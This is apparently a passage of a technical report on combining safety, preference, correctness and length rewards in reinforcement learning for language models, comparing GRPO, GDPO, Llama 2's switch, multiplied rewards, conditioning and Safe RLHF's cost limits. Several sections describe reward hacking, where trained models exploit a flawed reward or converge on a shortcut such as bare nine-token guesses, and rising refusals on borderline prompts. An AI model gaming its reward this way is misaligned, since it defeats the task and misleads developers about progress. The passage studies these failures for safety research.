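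Separate normalisation also limits how much a high preference score can offset a safety violation. In a group of n responses, no normalised reward can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 3.75 for 16 responses. A single unsafe response among 16 gets −3.75 for safety, so at equal weights even the highest possible preference advantage only brings its total to zero. But if half the group is unsafe, each unsafe response gets only −0.97 for safety, and a high preference score can make its total positive. Sparrow's standardised rewards had the same weakness.

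### What NVIDIA measured

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models to call external tools. A reward from −3 to 3 measured whether the call was correct, and a second reward of 0 or 1 checked the output's format. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model are average scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
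| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead shrank to 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

The third row shows the result of leaving out the division, which looks like a simpler fix because it separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the complete failure on format to unstable training, but the reward scales could also explain it. Without the division, the widest possible gap in format counts for a sixth as much as the widest gap in correctness. GDPO's lead over GRPO may also come partly from evening out the two scales, which a developer could do by rescaling the rewards once.

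The mathematics experiment avoids that problem because both rewards were 0 or 1. One was given for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
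| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Neither GRPO nor GDPO made any of these models more accurate on AIME than it was before training. GDPO shortened the answers more than GRPO did and lost less accuracy. On four other mathematics tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO every time with the smallest model. With the two larger models, it was more accurate in three comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one.

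Under both methods, the smallest model learned to meet the length limit within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. It then regained more of the lost correctness under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, the GRPO model's correctness began to fall again and its longest responses got longer. GDPO also did better when the researchers varied the reward weights or rewarded brevity only in correct answers.

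These rewards all measured task success, format or length. None came from a model trained on human preferences, so the experiments do not show how GDPO handles the noise in such a model's scores.

### When the rewards oppose each other

GDPO helps less with outright conflicts between rewards than the paper implies. The paper gives an example with three responses, in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). The total is 1 for every response, so GRPO gives them all zero advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. The paper says that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. It does for each reward separately, with (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, but at equal weights these add up to zero for every response.

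The problem is general. With two binary rewards, all the totals in a group can be equal only if both rewards are constant or if they are exact opposites, and in either case GDPO with equal weights gives every response an advantage of zero. Unequal weights break the tie between opposite rewards, but then the reward with the larger weight alone determines which responses are favoured. In the earlier prompt, A scores higher on preference and B on safety. If a group contains only copies of these two responses, the normalised rewards cancel at equal weights, however small the preference gap or serious the violation.

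Adding rewards before normalising them causes a different problem when the rewards conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that opposing rewards can make the totals nearly equal, so that GRPO divides by a number close to zero and magnifies the remaining noise. If two responses have totals of 1.00 and 1.01, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, the same as if the totals were far apart. Normalising each reward separately is arguably better here, because the opposing advantages cancel.

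Ichihara and colleagues observed something like this cancellation in a test with a learned preference reward. They paired a reward model that tends to score long answers higher with a reward for staying close to a reference length. With a Qwen model, GRPO raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalising the rewards separately left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues call this the best outcome when both rewards matter and conflict, but the same result would appear if the policy had learned very little.

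*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses cancellation by discarding the responses that cause it. The strict version drops any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. A softer version drops a response only when too little of its signal would remain after its advantages are added. Both versions also give less weight to prompts that lose many responses.

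The strict rule would discard A and C from the earlier three responses and keep only B, whose preference advantage is zero. B is the right response to encourage, but the rule does not directly penalise the well-liked unsafe response, whose probability falls only as B's rises. This seems a real drawback for safety training, because the responses that people like and a safety reward rejects are often the ones a developer most wants to suppress.

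### Rare successes and noisy scores

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare events more weight. If one response in 16 passes a test, it gets an advantage of 3.75, but if eight pass, each gets 0.97. Suppose eight responses are correct but badly formatted, one is wrong but well formatted, and seven fail both tests. The nine that pass one test have equal total rewards, but GDPO gives the wrong answer an advantage of 2.78 and each correct answer 0.72. This may help a policy learn a format it seldom produces, but a developer who cares mainly about correctness would be unlikely to choose this weighting.

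Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, object that a single outlier gives all the tied responses a negative advantage when rewards are standardised. For agents that practise dementia care, they replace each reward's standardised values with ranks between −1 and 1, with tied responses sharing the middle of their ranks. On a pass-or-fail reward with one success in 16 responses, ranking gives 1 to the success and −0.07 to each failure, while standardising gives 3.75 and −0.25. The proportions are the same, so ranking only limits the size of the update. It should help more with graded rewards, where one extreme value can shrink the differences between all the other standardised values.

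Small differences are a more serious problem for preference rewards, because a reward model gives different scores to almost any two responses, even ones people couldn't tell apart. For example, a correct answer might have a preference score of 2.00 and a wrong one 2.01. Adding the correctness rewards of 1 and 0 before normalising gives totals of 3.00 and 2.01, and the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.71. If each reward is normalised first, the correct answer gets 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for preference, so the 0.01 difference in preference cancels the correctness reward and the advantage is zero. In larger groups the two rewards would rarely cancel exactly, but the preference noise would still carry as much weight as the correctness reward.

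Evidence from single rewards supports the concern. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a learned preference reward, leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard and made responses more varied. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a fixed amount of noise, the minimum error in a prompt's update grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks, quadrupling when the standard deviation halves. The choice of normalisation mattered less with an exact correctness reward in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), where four variants of GRPO's normalisation finished within 4 percentage points of one another on a test of school mathematics.

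A fixed scale for each reward avoids the worst of this, because tiny differences stay tiny. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept them constant during training. This prevented reward hacking about as well as normalising within each group did, although the estimates may not suit text from another domain. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts rubric scores, a language model's overall grade and the results of code checks on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaves out the division. Training with the combined reward raised four models' average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

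### Later comparisons

Independent tests of separate normalisation have had mixed results. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a format-related reward with one for the model's own certainty. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalised separately, but drifted down when they were added before normalisation. Liu, Liu and colleagues repeated the tool-calling comparison with three models. With rewards for correctness and length, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on two of them, but the differences were within the variation between runs. When they added a format reward, GDPO led on all three, by 7.6, 0.1 and 3.8 points.

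*What Broke & Why* describes four failed attempts to apply a method similar to NVIDIA's, though its author distinguishes the two, to an agent that searches for answers. The agent's five rewards covered correctness, use of evidence, cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. None of the four runs beat a single combined reward that made the other terms depend on correctness. The book attributes this to correlated rewards and a diluted correctness signal. Dilution is plausible, because five uncorrelated rewards with equal weights would each have a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. But one run crashed and another ran out of memory, so the four failures are weaker evidence against the method than their number suggests.

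Two experiments from 2026 use learned preference rewards. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained models with separate reward models for usefulness and harmlessness. On a Llama model, the average score was 5.756 with GRPO and 5.760 with GDPO. On a Qwen model, it was 5.425 with GRPO and 5.600 with GDPO. Their strict filter scored higher on both models, at 5.808 on Llama and 5.703 on Qwen. The same two reward models supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit them would also have scored well.

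*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this report's subject because it combines a preference reward with an auxiliary one, though for models that generate images. The preference reward, PickScore, was trained on about 500,000 human choices between images. The auxiliary reward is a checklist of whether the image matches the prompt. Training on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1 per cent, and training on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5 per cent. Training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5 per cent and PickScore by 3.5 per cent. The checklist gain was larger than the 6.8 per cent from training on the checklist alone, so the two aims were evidently compatible much of the time for these images.

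## How can the reward be written so that one signal takes priority?

A weighted sum of two rewards lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A developer who wants safety or correctness to come first can combine the rewards differently. The main options are to switch between the scores, multiply them, or make the policy earn one reward before it can earn the other.

### Why a smaller weight may not change priorities

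Lowering the weight of the less important reward often fails, though it looks like an easier fix. Liu and colleagues tried it on DeepSeek-R1-7B in their GDPO experiments with correctness and length rewards. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

Normalisation explains part of this. In a group of two responses with unequal total rewards, GRPO assigns the same advantages however small the gap. If both responses are wrong and only one is short, a length weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 1. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that the weight cancels out in this way whenever no response in the group is correct. GDPO applies its weights after normalising, so a smaller weight does shrink these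 updates, but the policy can still learn only about length from such a group.

Equal weights also favor the easier reward. Suppose a shortcut always earns the easy reward, an honest attempt earns the hard one with probability ρ, and no response can earn both. The shortcut's expected reward is then higher by 1 − ρ. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO converges on the shortcut, even if the policy starts out making mostly honest attempts. If either strategy earns both rewards with probability η, the gap shrinks to (1 − η)(1 − ρ), but GRPO still converges on the shortcut. The proof averages out sampling noise and leaves out the KL penalty, which would somewhat limit the policy's shift toward the shortcut.

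A reward weight that is safe for one model may ruin another. The same researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with a deliberately flawed second reward that favoured any negative answer, although only about 5 per cent of the true answers were negative. The 1.7-billion-parameter model eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight they tried from 0.1 to 0.5. A weight of 0.1 did little harm to the 4-billion-parameter model, which solved 61.6 per cent of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63.4 per cent when trained on correctness alone.

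Weights that change during training can do better than fixed ones. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with equal weights on correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Their remedy raises the weight of any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 55.9 per cent before training, 37.5 after training with fixed weights and 60.7 after training with changing weights. Format compliance was 70.2 per cent with changing weights and 94.4 with fixed ones, so the remedy had changed the priorities.

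Fine adjustments to the weights seem to matter less. *RUBAS* compared one fixed set of safety-rubric weights for all tasks with weights that a grader model wrote for each task. On each of three models, the two approaches differed by at most 3 points in safety and 1 point in usefulness.

### Switching between two scores

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (2023) argues that a single model would have to choose the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones. The two models were less specialised than this argument suggests. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model picked the preferred response 64.5 per cent of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8 per cent. On the helpfulness comparisons, the safety model scored 56.2 per cent and the helpfulness model 63.2 per cent.

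For PPO, Meta combined the safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h, both between 0 and 1, with a switch:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is flagged or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Flagged prompts are those that Meta had tagged in advance as likely to draw an unsafe response. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe responses. If the prompt was unflagged, the reward for the other 45 per cent would be the helpfulness model's score.

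Meta then applied the logit function, log(R/(1 − R)), to undo the sigmoid that had mapped the score to between 0 and 1, and standardised the result. Meta found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

The threshold creates a large jump in reward. For example, two responses to an unflagged prompt might both have a helpfulness score of 0.9, but safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16. Before standardisation, the first gets a reward of logit(0.14), or −1.82, and the second gets logit(0.9), or 2.20, so a difference of 0.02 in safety becomes a difference of about 4 in reward.

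The switch can also rank an unsafe response above a safe one. If the second response were perfectly safe but had a helpfulness score of only 0.10, it would get −2.20 and rank below the unsafe one. This happens because the formula compares one response's safety score with another's helpfulness score, as if the two models used the same scale.

On flagged prompts, helpfulness has no effect on the reward. In the earlier example, the partial safe answer B and the refusal C both score 1 for safety, so the switch gives them the same reward. With β at 1, each would make up 42.2 per cent of responses, whereas refusals made up only 15.5 per cent under the equal-weight sum. The newsletter Interconnects said that Meta's method handles strong disagreement between the two models poorly, and noted a steep rise in refusals on borderline prompts. The switch and the safety data may each have contributed to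 that rise.

Other developers choose which reward to use based only on the prompt, as DeepSeek did for R1. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones. It passes the helpfulness score through a sigmoid so that both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and neither dominates.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses the probability that a judge model assigns to a response being safe as its safety reward. In two runs on a Llama model, training on this reward alone cut the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 4.0 and 15.3 per cent. But all 15 saved versions of the model lost to the untrained one on AlpacaEval. Adding a helpfulness reward on benign and general prompts raised the win rate against the untrained model to 59.4 and 53.2 per cent. On a Qwen model, the win rate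 stayed below 50 per cent. In three of the four runs, adding the helpfulness reward did not raise the attack success rate, so withholding it on harmful prompts seems to have protected most of the safety gain.

### Multiplying the scores

A prompt is not always clearly harmful or harmless. A question about igniting fireworks from a distance could come from a display technician or from someone building a bomb. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to comply with such requests or to refuse them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. On safety-related prompts, the reward is

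$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for milder or borderline ones. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

Suppose a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a general overview scores 0.5 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.09 and 0.50, so training favours the overview. If the detailed answer's violation is milder and it scores 0.6 for safety, its reward rises to 0.54 and training favours it instead.

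An equal-weight sum would have given these last two responses the same reward, 1.5. The product is therefore less strict than it looks. Because h + s can never exceed 1 + hs, the product prefers a violation to a fully safe response whenever an equal-weight sum does. The product's advantage is that once s is 0, making the answer more useful does not raise the reward, whereas under a sum each extra detail still would. A useless refusal likewise gets no reward for being safe.

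OpenAI tested the approach on two models with a setup similar to o4-mini's and the same architecture and data apart from their safety training. It also compared o3, which it had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's content policy, judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The last column shows how often they found each model strictly more helpful than the other in its pair.

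| Model | Responses rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Automatic grading on about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses were also less severe. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 per cent of them posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled test is better evidence.

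In the controlled test, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others, with a small decline on malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain may come from politer and more informative refusals.

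The test also does not show whether the product caused the gains, because the new method changed both the reward and the example responses that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. The new examples taught the model to choose between a full answer, a limited safe one and a refusal with alternatives.

Multiplying the rewards also works only if some responses can score well on both. When each reward is 0 or 1, the product equals the smaller of the two. Li and colleagues tested this minimum rule with one reward for correctness and another for answers under 200 tokens, so a correct but long answer earned nothing. The policy learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens, which was occasionally right. OpenAI's indirect helpfulness makes this outcome less likely, because the model can score well on both rewards even when it must decline a request.

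### Making one reward depend on another

Conditioning keeps the full reward for the more important goal and adds the second reward only once the first reaches a threshold t:

$$R = r_1 + w\,\tilde r_2, \qquad \tilde r_2 = \begin{cases} r_2 & \text{if } r_1 \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a reward function gives 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short enough, a plain sum gives the same total to a correct answer that is too long and a wrong answer that is short. If only correct answers can earn the length reward, the long correct answer still gets 1, but the short wrong answer gets 0. An answer that is both correct and short gets 2, so training still favors brevity.

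Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B. The table shows accuracy, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Test | GRPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, plain | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| AMC | 83.8% (0.6%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| MATH | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
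| Minerva | 53.2% (0.2%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.8% (0.1%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
| Olympiad | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 59.7% (0.4%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |

On AIME, conditioning with GDPO raised accuracy above the untrained model's 55.4 per cent. It also led to more over-long answers, though still far fewer than before training. Gains on the other tests were small or absent, and under GRPO only AIME improved.

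Conditioning also made the weights work as intended. Reducing the weight on the conditioned length reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers under both methods. A developer can therefore use the condition to set the priority and the weight to make finer adjustments.

Li and colleagues reach almost the same formula from their proof. For rewards of 0 or 1, with R_P for the primary goal and R_A for the auxiliary one, theirs is

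$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

When λ = 1, this reward is half the conditioned sum with equal weights, and GRPO's normalisation removes the factor of a half. A response that achieves only the auxiliary goal gets no reward. In the simple model with a shortcut, they prove that training then converges to the honest strategy for any positive λ, as long as honest attempts sometimes succeed.

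Their results for Qwen3-4B, with the length limit of 200 tokens, show how much the form of the reward can matter.

| Reward | Solved in four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal-weight sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 |
| Normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Conditioned | 58.1% | 175 |

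Treating brevity as a constraint also failed, at 22.2 per cent. Conditioning lowered accuracy by about 5 points and shortened the answers by 44 per cent. When the same model was trained to write programs, with a reward for speed, conditioning did not reduce accuracy and cut the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. All these experiments used an exact test of correctness as the primary reward. A learned preference reward would be a less reliable basis for the condition.

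### When the scores conflict or one is wrong

The next table applies each form to the earlier prompt, with safety as the controlling signal. Response A is thorough but unsafe, B is partial but safe, and C is a refusal. The product form uses halved preference scores so that they fall between 0 and 1.

| Form | Rewards for A, B and C | Signal that drops out | Jump in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, flagged prompt | 0, 1, 1 | Preference | None, unless the prompt is unflagged |
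| Multiplying | 0, 0.5, 0 | Each fades as the other nears zero | None |
| Conditioning | 0, 2, 1 | Preference, for unsafe responses | At the pass mark for safety |

Only conditioning puts B first, C second and A last, the order the safety policy required in the earlier example. Multiplying gives the unsafe answer and the refusal the same reward, unless the refusal gets some credit for indirect helpfulness.

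A jump in the reward at a threshold is useful when the threshold marks a real difference, such as whether an answer is correct. It is more harmful with a learned safety score, because small errors near the threshold can determine the whole reward. If the scores are multiplied instead, an error of 0.1 in the safety score changes the reward by at most 0.1.

Conditioning makes mistakes in the controlling signal more harmful. If a checker wrongly rejects a correct short answer, the policy loses both rewards, while under a plain sum it would still earn the brevity reward. If the checker accepts a wrong short answer, the policy earns both. Switching between rewards can remove the safety penalty entirely, as when Llama 2's safety model misses an unsafe response to an unflagged prompt and the response earns its full helpfulness score.

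The developer may also choose the wrong signal to control the others. If answers had to be short before they could earn any reward for correctness, a long correct answer would earn nothing. Li and colleagues suggest training the policy briefly on each reward alone and choosing the reward that moves it least from its starting point. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the policy towards strange new behaviour. On the Qwen models, the auxiliary reward moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did, so the test selected correctness every time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small movement does not guarantee a trustworthy reward. A flawed preference reward might well pass the test if it favours a style the model already uses.

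### Priority rules in recent training reports

Making another reward conditional on a preference reward requires a cutoff, and human comparisons do not supply one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, instead ranks responses to the same prompt against each other. A grader model, trained partly on human preferences, scores a group of 16 responses to each prompt, initially on a scale of 1 to 5. A response earns a bonus of 0.5 for having the shortest reasoning in the group and another 0.5 for having the shortest final answer, but only if its score is at or above the group's 80th percentile.

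This priority is only partial, because NVIDIA also adds a length adjustment that doesn't depend on quality. The adjustment gives the shortest reasoning in a group 0.5 points more than the longest, and does the same for final answers. A response with the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can outrank one with the longest of both, even if its quality score is almost a point lower. NVIDIA reports that responses became 30 per cent less verbose with no loss of accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same two mechanisms.

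*Rufus-Air* (2026) penalises over-long responses only when their raw preference score is positive. The zero point of such a score is arbitrary, so the penalty may apply to most responses on one prompt and to none on another. One of the training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) instead subtracts up to 0.25 from the reward of responses over 32,768 tokens, but only if that reward is no higher than the group's average. This second rule seems better when quality comes first, because a long response that scores above average keeps its full reward.

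The same report uses a switch to stop AI agents from causing side effects. An agent normally earns the share c of the task's criteria that it meets, minus a deduction for forbidden content. If it makes a change that nobody requested, its reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25. An agent that completes the task but causes a side effect therefore earns 0, the same as one that does nothing. Unlike Llama 2's switch, this one never gives an agent that commits a violation a higher reward than one that doesn't, apart from the effect of the content deduction, and it still gives violating agents more reward for meeting more of the criteria.

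Weng and colleagues say that their combined reward leaves severe conflicts between signals unresolved. They gradually reduce the weight of the language model's overall grade during training because they expect it to help most at the start, but they did not systematically test other schedules.

Developers can also avoid combining the rewards during reinforcement learning. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes training separate expert models for mathematics, human preference and other areas, then using their outputs to train a single model. The company in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* trained one expert per reward and merged the experts' weights. Training on all the rewards together from the same starting point scored slightly higher than the merged model on general chat (94.0 against 93.9), but lower on instruction following (0.770 against 0.799) and on calling functions in Russian (60.9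 against 66.0). Joint training roughly matched the merged model only when it began from the general expert and used 1.7 times the training budget.

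## How can safety be set as a limit instead of a weight?

A developer can usually decide how many unsafe responses are too many, but it is much harder to decide how many points of preference reward a safe response is worth. In constrained training, the developer sets only a limit on harm, and the training adjusts the weight on safety until the policy meets that limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to language models from safe reinforcement learning.

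### A cost with a fixed zero

A limit needs a score that means the same thing on every prompt, and comparisons alone do not provide one. Dai and colleagues therefore also had annotators label each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm such as hate speech and financial crime. The annotators then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69 per cent of the helpfulness rankings and 67 per cent of the safety rankings, compared with 62 per cent when they had to give a single overall preference.

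The researchers trained an ordinary reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness data. A higher cost means a more harmful response. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(x,y_2)\big)$$

where s is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual loss for comparisons. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Suppose both responses are safe and the model gives them costs of 3 and 1. The order is right, so the comparison term is only 0.13, but the label terms are 3.05 and 1.31. Lowering both costs by 4 leaves the comparison term unchanged and cuts the label terms to 0.31 and 0.05.

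On test data, the first cost model put 95.6 per cent of responses on the correct side of zero. The models from two later rounds of training did so for 84.5 and 85.9 per cent. Any limit on the cost is subject to these errors.

Researchers disagree about whether the cost model needs comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains it on individually labelled responses, partly because rankings depend on how annotators interpret the user's intent. The paper treats any content with a possible malicious use as unsafe, which seems likely to increase over-refusals. Dai and colleagues tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, but this improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did.

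### Raising and lowering the multiplier

Ideally, no response would cost more than zero. But reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Writing ℓ for the limit, the Lagrangian form of the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-\ell\big)$$

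The multiplier λ sets how heavily harm is penalised. The inner minimisation raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, to zero if necessary, once the average falls below the limit.

Training alternates between two updates. PPO updates the policy with a combined advantage built from separate advantages for reward and cost. The algorithm then updates the multiplier, using a moving average C̄ of recent costs:

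$$A=\frac{A_R-\lambda A_C}{1+\lambda},\qquad \ln\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C-\ell)$$

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. If λ is 1, the step size α is 0.01 and the average cost is 5 above the limit, one update raises λ by about 5 per cent.

Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with the multiplier. Dai and colleagues put half of the KL penalty into the reward and half into the cost, so after the division the penalty stays constant as λ grows, while the rest of the objective approaches −C. A strong enough KL penalty could therefore make a strict limit unreachable, however large λ became. Their penalty was weak (β = 0.1), so this probably made little difference.

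In the earlier example with three responses, suppose the unsafe answer A has a cost of 1, the safe answer B and refusal C have a cost of 0, and the average cost must be at most 0.05. A can then make up at most 5 per cent of responses. With the Lagrangian as first written and β at 1, λ has the same effect as the earlier safety weight. A's share was above the limit at a weight of 2 and below it at a weight of 4, so λ settles between them, at about 3.63, where A, B and C make up 5.0, 69.5 and 25.5 per cent of responses.

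### What Safe RLHF achieved

The experiments used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model built on Meta's first LLaMA. Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times. In each round, they collected new responses and annotations and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

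They compared the final model with Alpaca-7B using Elo scores, a rating system from chess that converts wins and losses into points.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | +364 | +238 |
| GPT-4 | +245 | +268 |

A lead of 364 points corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 238 to about 80 per cent. Annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's.

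These improvements are large, but the starting model was weak. They also don't show how much the limit contributed, because three rounds of new data and adversarial prompts would probably have improved a model trained with a weighted sum too.

Later work has kept the basic design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that handle images as well as text, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats a limit on the average cost as the standard formulation.

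### Why a limit is also a weight

For any fixed λ, the term λℓ in the Lagrangian is a constant and does not affect which policy is best. The rest is a weighted sum, R − λC, with a KL penalty. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to reduce constrained training to ordinary training with the right weight. The result requires that some policy can do strictly better than the limit.

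The reasoning is short. Let J(π) be a policy's average preference reward minus its KL penalty. Suppose π\* maximises J(π) − λE[C] for some positive λ, and its average cost is exactly ℓ. For any other policy π,

$$J(\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi^*)+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C]-\ell\big)$$

If π also meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so J(π) cannot exceed J(π\*), meaning no policy within the limit is better than the one that maximizes the weighted sum. If the unconstrained policy already meets the limit, the right weight is zero.

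At the optimum, any policy produced by setting a limit could also be produced by a weighted sum, but setting a limit gives the developer a way to find the weight, λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows this in a simpler setting, where the developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest R − λC. With Llama and Qwen models, values of λ below the calculated one violated the limit, and larger values reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

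This makes one of Dai and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They trained models with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 judged that none matched Safe RLHF's balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. In theory, some fixed weight should do as well. The best candidates were 1 and 2, and the next weight they tried was 5, so they may have skipped the one that would match. Safe RLHF's changing weight may also help the policy during training, since PPO doesn't reliably reach the optimum.

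A limit is most useful when the reward model changes, because the developer doesn't have to refit the weight by hand. If the reward model's scale doubled in the three-response example, the multiplier would rise from 3.63 to 4.82, keeping the unsafe share at 5.0 per cent.

A limit on unsafe answers does not restrict refusals, which need a separate limit. Adding a 10 per cent cap on refusals to the 5 per cent cap on unsafe answers would leave B with 85 per cent. The multipliers would be 3.83 for unsafe answers and 1.14 for refusals.

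*Certifiable Safe RLHF* avoids searching for λ by using a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. In the example, any penalty strength above 3.63 gives exactly 5 per cent, because the penalty disappears once the policy meets the limit. The developer still has to choose a large enough penalty strength, but doesn't need to find an exact value.

### What an average permits

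A limit on the average lets good results on some prompts offset bad results on others. Suppose half of the training prompts are like the earlier example, and on the other half people like the unsafe answer more, so its preference score is 5 instead of 2. The table compares a 5 per cent limit on the average with the same limit on each prompt.

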